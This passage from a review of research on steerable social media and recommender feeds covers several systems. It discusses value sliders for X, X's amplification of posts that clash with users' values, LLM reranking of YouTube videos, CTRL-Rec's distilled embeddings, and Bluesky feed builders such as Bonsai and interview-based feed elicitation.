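The second study, with 250 people, let participants set the weights with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move from one to five sliders or all 19. People who moved one slider later picked out their own feed 73% of the time, and people who moved more than one did so 62% of the time. On the same assumption about guessing, the first group actually recognized their feed in about 45% of trials and the second in 23%. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the trend they had planned to test, a steady decline with each extra slider, was not statistically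 significant. Still, most people care about more than one value, and participants who moved more than one slider had trouble recognizing the feed that resulted.

Among people who could use all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the value-ranked feed had almost no relation to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The weights people chose matched their survey answers moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. The two need not match perfectly, since someone can value tradition in their own life without wanting to read about it on X.

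Participants in the two studies were looking for a named value, or for the effect of their own settings, and earned a 50-cent bonus for getting all four trials right. They weren't asked which feed they would rather read. The results show that the controls work at a basic level, but not that people like the resulting feeds.

### What X amplified and what its users valued

Such controls would be less useful if X's algorithm already favored posts that fit its users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, with 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They surveyed how much each participant cared about Schwartz's 19 values. They then used a browser extension to collect each participant's For You feed and posts from accounts the participant followed, and a language model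 to rate the values in the posts.

The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, then compared the results with people's own priorities. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with users' own values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | +0.30 |
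| Values the algorithm amplified, all users | −0.15 |
| Values the algorithm amplified, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Values the algorithm amplified, Republicans | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that roughly shared their values, but the algorithm's selection from those accounts slightly favored posts that clashed with those values. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes such posts as more likely to be amplified than posts that fit users' values. The correlation of −0.15 matches that description in direction, but it is weak and doesn't show how many extra posts users saw. The estimate also leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was 0.04 for Republicans and −0.20 for Democrats.

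Epstein and colleagues seem to have estimated a single pattern of amplification across all users. If so, the correlations compare X's general tilt with each person's values and don't measure what X amplified in that person's own feed. X tilted toward posts about rules, social order and tradition, and away from posts about caring and concern for others. This tilt may account for much of the gap between the parties. It also fits the slider settings in the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, which increased caring and similar values more than achievement, power or wealth.

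The proposed explanation is that people argue with posts they dislike. The posts that participants liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a few angry replies could lead the ranking to show someone many more infuriating posts. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the study was observational and recorded only about 65 replies, 6.8% of its 961 interactions.

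The 2024 figures also describe an algorithm that X has since partly replaced. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in a post on X that angry replies had been bringing people more rage bait. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that X now gives much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Grok was already ranking X's main feeds by November 2025.

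Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues also overestimated how well the algorithm fitted their values. This matters for any feed that relies on users' instructions, because people who don't notice a mismatch have little reason to correct it.

### The risk of an echo

Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, warned that value-based ranking could do little more than echo personal tastes, according to Stanford University. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be a "very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people would want to see a range of views if they stopped to think.

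The worry has some basis. Values tend to go with political views, so a conservative who gives more weight to tradition and a liberal who gives more weight to equality may each see less of the other side without asking to. Milli and colleagues found a similar effect in the Twitter audit when they ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. But neither Kolluri and colleagues nor Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reported how their rankings changed the political mix of users' feeds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

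Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can push any one value, so that nobody can filter out its opposite completely. That would protect variety but override some people's considered wishes. A milder option would be to let users ask for variety directly, but the ranking would then have to score the feed as a whole.

### What happens when a language model personalizes political videos

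More direct evidence about one-sided feeds comes from YouTube. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had language models rank 30 videos that YouTube recommended next to a person, using summaries of those videos and of the last ten the person had watched. The viewers had not chosen any values, so the study tests how a model ranks videos when it has to infer what someone wants from their behavior.

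The researchers wrote two prompts. In the first, they asked the model only to rank videos to fit the viewer's history. In the second, they also asked it to broaden the range of topics and political views, and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. They used American adults' browsing data from 2021 and 2022, and automated accounts replayed the viewing histories to collect YouTube's recommendations. The main results cover 76 people's right-leaning viewing sessions, because the sample had few left-leaning ones.

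The table shows how often a video of each kind ranked above a video that was not of that kind, so 50% means the ranking was neutral. The three figures in each cell are for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Prompt to personalize | Prompt with added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to what the viewer watched next | 50% | 58%, 62%, 64% | 51%, 54%, 55% |
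| On the viewer's main topics | 51% | 57%, 60%, 61% | 54%, 55%, 55% |
| Shares the viewer's political lean | 50% | 59%, 64%, 71% | 46%, 41%, 46% |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 48% | 61%, 50%, 62% | 43%, 24%, 29% |

When asked only to personalize, all three models found more relevant videos and favored the viewer's political side. Two of them also moved up conspiratorial and extreme videos. With higher positions weighted more heavily, such videos made up 35% of the top five in those two models' rankings, compared with 20% in YouTube's.

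A simpler method that ranked videos by how closely their text resembled the viewing history raised conspiratorial and extreme videos even more than language models did, to 68% on the table's scale. The problem seems to come from matching people's past behavior closely, with or without a language model.

The second prompt reduced the share of harmful videos in the top five to between 10% and 15%, below YouTube's own level. The rankings lost most of their gain in relevance, but were still about as relevant as YouTube's or slightly better. The second prompt also undid the political narrowing that the first had caused, but the top ten videos were no more politically varied than YouTube's.

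GPT-4o-mini's labels for harmful videos are rough. When Ghasemian and colleagues checked a sample, human judges agreed with the label on only 62% of the videos it had flagged. No viewer saw the re-ranked lists, so the study measures which videos people would have been offered but not whether they would have watched them.

The choice of model mattered as well as the prompt. When the researchers explicitly asked for partisan content in a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests, while the other two models complied. Two platforms with identical text boxes could therefore respond to a request for "more from my side" in opposite ways if they used different models.

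Changing the prompt may also fail to remove a model's biases. Pagan and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pick ten posts out of 100, using six different prompts and no information about any user. The models favored more polarized posts under nearly all the prompts. This bias was second-strongest when the prompt just said to rank the posts, and it remained when the prompt asked for informative ones. The models were older than two of the three in the YouTube study. Alexandria leaves less room for such biases because the model only rates each post against a definition, and the user's weights determine the order. That is a good reason to prefer explicit scores to asking a model for the best posts.

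### Posts that never reach the extension

Re-ranking can't show a post that X didn't send. Alexandria works with about 70 posts at a time, which X's algorithm has already selected, largely for engagement. If one post in a hundred strongly expresses some value, about half of all batches of 70 will contain no such post, and the user won't see one even with that value's slider at its maximum. Later batches don't help much, because the first posts are already on the screen by then. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which also used an extension to re-rank feeds, stopped re-ranking after the first batch for this reason.

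Piccardi and colleagues point out that an extension can demote posts more easily than it can promote them. It can push a hostile post far down the feed or remove it, but it can promote a thoughtful one only if the feed already contains one. Researchers can insert posts from elsewhere, but they have to find suitable ones and make them work like normal posts. A platform could instead apply the user's choices when it retrieves posts, as CTRL-Rec does with written requests.

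Choosing a value is also less precise than writing a request. Raising "Tradition" could bring up posts about a religious festival, a family recipe or a campaign against immigration. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a user who wants caring and social stability to count only in political posts. The user can't specify this with the study's sliders but could in a written request.

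## CTRL-Rec: adding a written request to an engagement ranker

CTRL-Rec runs inside a platform's own recommender, unlike a browser extension, so a written request can affect retrieval as well as ranking. Carroll and colleagues published the full version in October 2025 and tested it on movies, because few public datasets have both a large, current set of items and records of what people engaged with.

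### One more term in the sum

CTRL-Rec keeps the platform's existing weighted-sum score and adds a term for the request:

new score(u, i, r) = score(u, i) + w · v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, v(u, i, r) is the predicted satisfaction of user u with item i given that request, and w is the weight on the request. Without a request, the feed does not change. Two people who both write "something funny" can get different movies because their base scores differ.

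A language model can estimate v by reading the request and a description of the movie, then rating the match from 1 to 5. Carroll and colleagues get a finer score by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a 3 a probability of 10%, a 4 60% and a 5 30%, the score is 4.2.

But this requires a separate judgment for every combination of item and request. If 1,000 people write requests at the same moment and the platform has 10 million items, the model has to make 10 billion judgments while they wait. The platform could reduce that number by having the model judge only the items that retrieval has already selected, but then the request couldn't affect which items are retrieved.

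### Turning the judgments into embeddings

CTRL-Rec therefore uses the language model as a judge only during training. The researchers distill its judgments, which means that they train smaller and faster models to reproduce them. These models produce embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a piece of text. One embedding represents the user's request and another represents the item. Training adjusts them until their dot product, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, is close to the judge's score:

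v(u, i, r) ≈ (embedding of user and request) · (embedding of item)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If a request's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a movie at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a movie at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18.

The platform can compute the item embeddings in advance, so each new request requires only one more embedding and simple arithmetic. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, this is at least 100 million times more efficient than querying the language model directly. Many retrieval systems already search for items with high dot products, so a request can influence retrieval as well as ranking.

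A language model also wrote the training requests, which fall into ten categories. They include passing moods ("need something short"), standing rules, comparisons with other movies, and logical conditions such as 1990s horror without zombies. Aspirational requests, which ask for help learning to appreciate a kind of film, come closest to reflective preferences. But v is a language model's estimate of what would satisfy people, so if the judge misjudges a film as gentle, the embeddings will learn the same mistake.

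Movies also make the task easier. A language model wrote the summaries from each movie's title alone, which works because its training data covers most well-known films. That data would contain nothing about a newly uploaded video.

### Requests that embeddings handle badly

Embeddings are known to handle requests to see less of something poorly. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested recommenders that work from a written profile of the user. They added a sentence asking for more or less of one of 94 features (19 genres and 75 content warnings such as "the dog dies"), then measured the chance that a movie with the feature ranked above one without it.

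When the sentence was a request for more, an off-the-shelf embedding model raised that chance by 6.4 percentage points. When it was a request for less, the model still raised the chance, by 4.7 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, positive or negative, moves the profile's embedding closer to those of movies about it. A language model that scored each movie separately lowered the chance for requests for less, but only by 2.7 points.

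CTRL-Rec should be less prone to this error, because its training requests include things to avoid and its embeddings are trained using a judge that can correctly interpret "no horror". Carroll and colleagues reported in an earlier workshop version that the method outperformed simple embedding-based retrieval. But training can't supply facts that are missing from an item's description. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, asking to avoid movies in which the dog dies changed the ranking by about a tenth of a point. When the researchers stated in each description whether the requested content warning applied, the average effect of asking for less of that content rose from 1.7 points to 17.2. They used a small language model, and a stronger one would have information about more plots, but no model can determine the plot of a new video from its title.

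*Give Users the Wheel*, by Lyu, Hou and colleagues (2026), also finds that exclusion is harder. Its system uses the request to change its representation of the user's tastes before retrieving items, with separate components for "show me" and "don't show me". The paper compares this system with hard filters, which remove every item of the wrong genre. On requests for a genre, the system ranked the right items 13% to 77% better than the best filter across two datasets and two underlying recommenders. On requests to avoid a genre, it did better in two of the four comparisons and slightly worse in the other two. A platform that receives the request "never show me horror" may do best to apply an ordinary filter.

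Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, by Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), proves that for embeddings with a given number of dimensions, no request can retrieve certain sets of items as its top results. Each set needs its own request embedding, these embeddings must be a minimum distance apart, and only a limited number fit in the space. With a million items and a clear gap in score between wanted and unwanted ones, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions to make every set of 10 retrievable, and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

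This limit matters less than it might seem, because people don't ask for random sets of movies, and the embeddings of comedies tend to be close together. Requests that join unrelated things, such as silent films and documentaries about bees, are more likely to run into it. Weller and colleagues, who did not test CTRL-Rec, also found that leading embedding models failed on very simple questions, such as who likes apples, when the test covered many different combinations of right answers.

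### Why CTRL-Rec combines ranks

The base score and v are on different scales. A predicted probability of a like might run from 0.001 to 0.05, while the judge's ratings run from 1 to 5. If a platform added them with equal weights, the request would dominate the ranking. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by combining each item's position in the engagement order with its position in the request order.

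Ranks discard the distances between scores, which can make the combined results worse. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, compared two ways of merging results from a keyword search and an embedding search. One used ranks, and the other rescaled the scores to a common range and took a weighted average. The weighted average gave better results, and a handful of labeled examples was enough to choose its weight. The study tested text search and used a different rank formula from CTRL-Rec's, but its findings are a good reason to try rescaled scores in feeds too.

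The loss would be most visible when no item fits the request. Suppose a user asks for pottery and the platform has none. Every item gets a similarly low v, so combining scores would hardly change the feed. Combining ranks still puts some item first, so a heavily weighted request could push a cake-decorating video above everything the user likes because it was the closest match to pottery.

Ranks can also discard emphasis. "Maybe a comedy" and "only comedies" produce the same feed if they put the items in the same order.

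### The same request at three weights

One of the paper's own examples is a user who asks for respectful posts from a different perspective. Suppose four posts are available. Let w be the request's share of the total, so that

combined rank = (1 − w) · engagement rank + w · request rank

and the post with the lowest result goes first. (A share of w is equivalent to a weight of w/(1 − w) on the request when the engagement rank has a weight of 1.)

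| Post | Engagement rank | Request rank | w = 0.1 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry clip attacking the other party | 1 | 4 | 1.3 (1st) | 2.8 (3rd) | 3.985 (4th) |
| Friendly debate between two columnists | 2 | 2 | 2.0 (2nd) | 2.0 (1st) | 2.0 (2nd) |
| Neutral report on a local election | 3 | 3 | 3.0 (3rd) | 3.0 (4th) | 3.0 (3rd) |
| Thoughtful essay from the other side | 4 | 1 | 3.7 (4th) | 2.2 (2nd) | 1.015 (1st) |

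In this example, any request weight below a third, such as 0.1, leaves the engagement order unchanged, with the angry clip on top. At 0.6, the debate and the essay lead. At any weight above two thirds, such as 0.995, the feed follows the request exactly.

Carroll and colleagues set the trade-off at 0.995 in their user study. If that is the request's share, a movie ranked one place below another in the request order must be more than 199 places above it in the engagement order to overtake it. Gaps that large are possible among thousands of movies, so a person's history still helps to choose among films that fit the request about equally well.

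### Who sets the weight

The researchers set the weight of the user's request in the study, but on a live platform the company would set it, presumably by A/B test, as it does with the other weights. If the company chose the weight that maximized retention, it might well end up with a low one. It could then offer a text box, accept every request and change the feed very little. A user disappointed by the feed couldn't tell whether the weight was low, the software had misinterpreted the request, or nothing suitable existed. Users of topic lists such as Meta's Your Algorithm face the same uncertainty.

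Some later systems have no separate weight to set for the request. *CRAMER* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the request to switch off selected rows and columns of a trained recommender's internal matrices. It learns which ones to switch off by being trained to predict the item the user went on to choose, so the balance between the request and the user's history comes from behavior. If someone asks for documentaries and then watches a thriller, the thriller counts as the right answer. That may be sensible when the request was a passing thought, but it poorly serves someone who was trying to change their habits. CTRL-Rec's judge avoids this problem because it rates how well an item fits the request, regardless of what the person clicked next.

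Users could also set the weight themselves. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) presents a tool for the social network Bluesky that lets people filter posts and put their own weights on authors and keywords. The seven people in the paper's first study used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree. One mostly avoided filters for fear of missing something. A text box could make the same distinction by asking users how strictly to apply each request.

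Being able to lower the weight of the written request would suit at least one person who tried CTRL-Rec. She wrote a detailed request, then decided "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want" and deliberately made it vaguer to reduce its influence on her feed.

### How far a request can move the recommendations

Carroll and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users on MovieLens, a public collection of movie ratings. They started with one user's recommendations and measured how close the available controls could bring them to another user's, using the difference between the two lists' average embeddings as the distance.

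For the comparison, a program searched for the combination of genre and decade filters that came closest to the target. For CTRL-Rec, a language model played the user. It looked at the current list and the target, wrote a request to move the list closer to the target, and revised the request up to three times. It could also use some or all of the filters the program had found.

Filters alone closed most of the gap when the two lists started far apart. CTRL-Rec closed up to about 45% of the remaining distance for the more distant pairs, and about 30% for the closest ones. If filters closed 80% of a gap, for example, closing 45% of the rest would bring the total to 89%. That 9-point gain is useful, but much smaller than 45% of the original gap.

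Unlike a real user, the simulated user could see the list it was trying to reach, and the researchers kept its best attempt. The measure compares averages, so a list can be close to the target without containing the same movies. The two lists often had no movies in common, although overlap generally rose as distance fell. The experiment therefore shows that suitable requests often exist, but a person still has to think of them.

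### Nineteen Letterboxd users

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate movies. Each participant imported their ratings and spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with CTRL-Rec plus genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the filters alone. The order varied between participants. Both versions started from a recommender trained on engagement.

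| Measure | CTRL-Rec and filters | Filters only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Could express preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Took a lot of effort (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Found the filters valuable (1–7) | 4.2 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Movies marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | No |
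| Movies marked "Watched" | 5% | 15% | Yes |

The gain in expression is large and convincing, but not surprising, since the alternative was a menu of genres and decades. The gains in control and satisfaction are less certain because both had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and participants could almost certainly tell which version had the new feature.

The interviews help explain the ratings. One participant knew the "vibe" they wanted but couldn't match it to a genre. Another wanted a film about food that would help explain an anthropological problem. Some asked for movies to watch with a partner or friends, which a recommender trained on one person's ratings can't predict.

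### Whether engagement held up

Carroll and colleagues conclude that CTRL-Rec improved control and satisfaction "without compromising user engagement". Their evidence on engagement is that people marked 16% of movies as interesting with it and 14% without it. But failing to find a difference among 19 people doesn't show that there is none. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is fairly large, with an average difference between the two versions of roughly two thirds of the standard deviation of individual differences. The study could easily have missed a moderate fall in engagement.

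CTRL-Rec's figure may also be slightly higher because the filters-only version recommended three times as many movies that people had already seen. If participants pressed "Interested" only for movies they hadn't seen, they pressed it for about 17% of those movies in both versions. Some of the gain in satisfaction might come simply from recommending fewer movies people have seen, which a platform that knows what they have watched could do without a text box.

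"Interested" is also a weak proxy for what platforms mean by engagement. Participants pressed it while following an instruction to look for good movies. Nobody watched a movie in the study, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone came back the next day. On a video feed, a written request might shorten sessions by removing the clips that people find hardest to stop watching, but a study of eight minutes of movie selection can't detect that effect.

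At a weight of 0.995, the request almost completely controlled the order, and people still found about as many movies that appealed to them. If giving up most of the engagement ranking had made the recommendations much worse, even this small study would probably have shown it. But people choosing a film are already deliberating, so their requests and choices are likely to agree, while someone scrolling in bed may ask for one thing and tap on another. Letterboxd users are also film enthusiasts, with more to say about what they want than most people have about their feeds.

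Both versions in the study had filters, so the study tested what a text box adds to them. That is a tougher test of CTRL-Rec than a comparison with a plain engagement-trained feed, but it leaves open how either version would compare with the feeds most people use, where they simply scroll.

### Requests about the whole feed

Like the value library for X, CTRL-Rec scores one item at a time, so it can't handle a request about the mix of items. Carroll and colleagues give the example of wanting half the recommendations to be of one type and half of another. If someone asks for half comedies and half documentaries, every good comedy or documentary fits equally well, and the engagement ranking could fill the page with comedies. The training requests include some that ask for recommendations "more diverse than lately", but the method can't check whether the finished list is diverse. A platform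 could add a re-ranking step that counts how many items of each type it has chosen so far.

Requests about how much to watch would need yet another mechanism. Zhou and colleagues mention a user who asks the system not to encourage more than two movies a week. A person might write such a request after reflecting on their habits, but it provides no basis for ranking one movie above another. To follow it, the platform would have to count the movies the user watches each week and stop recommending them after the second.

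## Feeds that Bluesky users write for themselves

Bluesky is a social network of short public posts, similar to X, where anyone can build a feed and offer it to other users. A feed builder on Bluesky can search the network for posts, which a browser extension on X cannot do, so a written request can affect which posts are retrieved, without the company's help.

### Why outsiders can build feeds on Bluesky

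Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that gives outside developers access to public posts. A custom feed is a program on a server outside Bluesky. When a user opens the feed, the Bluesky app requests posts from that server and displays the results. Bluesky introduced these feeds in May 2023, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). Users can subscribe to several and switch between them. The default is a chronological feed of the accounts a person follows.

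Bluesky's openness is company policy. Jay Graber, then its chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that the company was "taking pieces of the social experience and handing them to third parties". Researchers work on Bluesky because of this openness. Schwarz (2026) explains in *What happens when social media users take back control?* that Bonsai, the first system below, needs a network that lets outside software read and deliver posts.

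Few users had built a feed by 2024. According to *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network when it had about 5 million users, 18,352 people, or about one in 270, had made 39,639 feeds. About 139,000 people, or 2.8%, had publicly liked a feed. More may have followed one, since Bluesky keeps private which feeds people pin to their home screens. One of the most-liked feeds was advertised as learning what the user likes, so even on Bluesky some people preferred to let software work out their tastes.

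At that time, people had to build feeds by writing code or using a tool to set rules about keywords and accounts. In March 2026 Graber unveiled Attie, an app that uses Anthropic's model Claude to build feeds from plain-language descriptions. It opened by invitation only, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). Tangermann's *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (2026) reports that many Bluesky users were hostile to it. By October Bluesky had 47 million registered users and had extended Attie to websites, games and quizzes, according to 24matins' *Attie* (2026).

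### One request through Bonsai's four stages

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written description into a Bluesky feed by planning, sourcing, curating and ranking. A user could write, for example, "Cheerful posts about cats and dogs, with no ads and no sad stories."

In planning, the language model GPT-4o turns the sentence into settings. It produces five to eight single-word search terms, such as "dogs", "pets" and "adorable", which Bonsai looks up in a database of 1,277 existing feeds, 205 starter packs (ready-made sets of accounts) and 300 lists. The user then sees suggested sources and rules, and can edit all of them. The sources might include a feed of tuxedo cats, a search for "dog" and the accounts the user already follows. The rules might be to strongly prefer cute photos of cats and dogs and never show ads or distressing stories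 about animals.

In sourcing, Bonsai collects up to 100 posts per source from the past four days and checks for new ones every half hour. The pet feed has three sources, so it starts from at most 300 candidates.

When Bonsai curates a feed, GPT-4o scores each post's text and images from 0 to 10 against the user's rules. Strongly preferred posts get 8 to 10, preferred posts 5 to 7, posts that no rule covers 3 or 4, and posts to show less often 1 or 2. Bonsai removes posts that score 0. A post about tax law from an account the user follows breaks none of the pet rules, so it stays. El Malki and colleagues did this deliberately, instructing the model in their prompt to include neutral posts for variety. A user who wants only pets has to add a rule against everything else, as the researchers did in their demonstration feed, Paw Paradise.

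In ranking, Bonsai orders the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines the three positions:

combined rank = w₁ · relevance rank + w₂ · recency rank + w₃ · popularity rank

Each post's score is a weighted average of its three ranks, and the post with the lowest score appears first. Users set the weights by picking one of four presets, including "Focused", which favors relevance, and "Balanced", which treats all three ranks equally. Suppose only three posts remain. A video of a puppy learning to swim ranks first for relevance and last for the other two measures. A grooming tip ranks second for relevance, and first and second for the others. A popular argument about dogs off the leash ranks third for relevance, and second and first for the others. Under "Balanced", the grooming tip scores 1.67, the argument 2.0 and the puppy video 2.33, so the post that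 best fits the request comes last. Including popularity also brings engagement back into the feed, since each reply counts twice as much as a like, whether or not the reply is friendly.

To check the output, seven people judged 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds. They rated 70% as relevant or better and 16% as irrelevant, and said Bonsai should have excluded another 7%. They compared the posts with the written rules, though, so the check doesn't measure whether the rules captured what their writers wanted.

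### What 15 people did with Bonsai

Fifteen Bluesky users tried the system for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025, with interviews at the start and end. All but one were academics, and five already used custom feeds.

They built 36 feeds. Twenty combined different topics, such as quantum computing and European politics, and the other 16 covered a single topic, such as college basketball. Fifteen included instructions to remove or reduce something. Twenty-three specified a format, such as links to code, 14 restricted the language or region, and six referred to the user's network of contacts.

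During the study, the median participant loaded a feed about 68 times a week, with a range of 8 to 264. Four people put serious work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were happy with the first version and made few changes. For the other six, the first feed fell short, and they either stopped using it or started again with a different one. One participant said a basketball feed would become their default if Bonsai stayed available, but the researchers did not follow anyone after the second interview.

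The benefit that participants described most concretely was seeing someone's posts on one topic without their posts on another. One participant had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics on Bluesky but still saw it. With Bonsai, they could read researchers' posts about their research without the political ones. Another found accounts they would otherwise never have encountered, and a third got articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow. Bonsai ignores users' own engagement entirely, so participants could like or reply to a post without worrying that similar ones would fill their feed, which several enjoyed.

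These are participants' impressions, and the study had no control group. They are also weak evidence of how Bonsai compares with engagement-trained feeds, because nine of the 15 participants had been using only the chronological feed on Bluesky. El Malki and colleagues note that Bluesky's engagement-based feeds are weaker than those of larger platforms. Two participants were quite content with how their behavior steered recommendations on other platforms.

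Part of the effort was putting preferences into words, which engagement-trained feeds don't require. One person wanted fewer posts recommending tools, but these weren't advertisements and the person couldn't define them. Another found it hard to describe their sense of humor. A third wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it.

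Bonsai also accepted requests that it couldn't fulfill. One participant asked for people nearby and for accounts that their contacts follow. Bonsai had no location data and couldn't suggest accounts from the user's network, but it built a feed anyway. The participant found the result overwhelming and eventually made a feed about zines instead. A message saying that Bonsai couldn't search by location would have spared the participant the failed attempt.

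### What a first request leaves out

The pet request leaves most decisions open. A shelter's appeal for someone to adopt an old dog might count as an ad, a sad story or a post the user wants. The request also doesn't specify whether to include parrots, a vet's warning about grapes, or a fond tribute to a cat that died last week. Bonsai has to decide each case. It can follow every word of the request and still produce a feed the user dislikes, and the user may not know which missing instruction caused the problem.

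Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. They attribute it to people's tendency to think they understand something until they have to explain it step by step, and to plan for the ideal case without foreseeing what could go wrong. One participant in their study asked for funny videos with good editing and jokes, then preferred a feed with more political satire. Another wanted sports scores and injury reports and got a feed mostly about soccer, when the sports they had in mind were American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

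### Questions in place of an empty box

Popowski and colleagues tested a remedy in which a language model, GPT-5, interviews the user. The questions cover first the purpose of the feed, then topics, including ones at the edges of the subject, and finally qualities such as tone. They come one at a time, with examples, and the target is two or three per stage. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential.

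One person wrote that they wanted to learn about current events and what was happening in their community. The model asked which city or region they meant, and they said northeast Ohio. The feed built after the interview had more local news than the one built from the original sentence, which had included irrelevant weather alerts.

At the end, the model writes a specification, often many times longer than the original request, that describes the best kinds of posts, acceptable ones, and ones to avoid. A language model then applies it in two steps, first removing off-topic posts and then scoring the rest. The researchers separated the steps because a single score had let through off-topic posts that did well on everything else.

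The main study had 400 American participants from two sites that pay people to take part in research. Each chose a type of feed and wrote a description of it with very little guidance. The feed built from that description was the baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to the interview or a form. The form prompted people to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid, and they then wrote a new description themselves. The same system built both feeds from a fixed set of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw the top 20 posts of each feed side by side, in random order, rated every post and said which feed they preferred.

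| Overall preference | Interview group | Form group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the baseline | 29% | 28% |

The interview's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant, and so was the difference between the two groups. The form had no reliable advantage over the baseline. Everyone wrote the baseline description first, so practice might have improved the second one, but the form group had the same practice and improved little. Many people in that group barely changed what they had written, and some couldn't tell their two feeds apart. A general reminder to think about tone or edge cases seems to help little. People could answer a specific question about their own subject much more easily.

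The baseline feed was also built from a written request, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a feed and can't show whether either would beat an engagement-trained one. The results suggest that the single text boxes on Threads and YouTube may get much less out of language steering than they could, since a text box with little guidance is close to the baseline.

### Better posts, but not always a better feed

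Ratings of individual posts agreed with the overall preference in the main study. People in the interview group liked 56% of the posts in the new feed and 50% in the baseline. They disliked 22% of the posts in the new feed and 28% in the baseline. In a feed of 20 posts, this is roughly one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The share of disliked posts fell by only about a fifth. The form produced no reliable change in these ratings either.

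An earlier study with 102 people produced a less consistent result. Participants approved of 67% of the posts in interview feeds, compared with 60% in the baseline, but their overall preferences split almost evenly: 40% for the interview feed, 38% for the baseline and 22% neutral. Only some of the 102 had the interview, so the study could have missed a modest overall preference. But better posts don't always make a better feed, because they can be repetitive, which people can't see when they rate one post at a time. In the main study, several people who preferred the baseline found the interview feed repetitive.

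After the earlier study, Popowski and colleagues made the interviewer less fussy and added the question about how much each preference mattered. These changes may explain the clearer result in the main study, but they also changed the recruitment and the rating scales, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the interview changes.

The interview also affected how participants judged posts. Those who had been interviewed rated their baseline posts lower than the form group rated theirs. The questions may have made them clearer about what they wanted, and so harder to please, but the model's suggestions may also have influenced their answers. Participants often repeated these suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them. Someone who agrees that light sarcasm is fine because the model offered it as an option may have discovered a preference or just picked an answer. Asking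 again a week later would be one way to find out, but the study took place in a single session of about 40 minutes.

Participants may also have recognized which feed came from the interview and favored it because they had worked harder on it. Few of them minded the work. Average frustration was 3.4 out of 20 for the interview and 4.0 for the form, and people found both about equally demanding. The most common complaint about the interview was that the model replied slowly.

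### When more detail makes a feed worse

Nearly three in ten people in the interview group preferred the feed built from their own first attempt. One reason is that a long specification can obscure what matters most. In the earlier study, a participant asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn, perhaps about new places. The interview produced a 170-word specification about how high-fashion ateliers work. The participant preferred the baseline feed because it had more positive posts. The baseline system had only a sentence or two to work from, so it had to give positivity a lot of weight.

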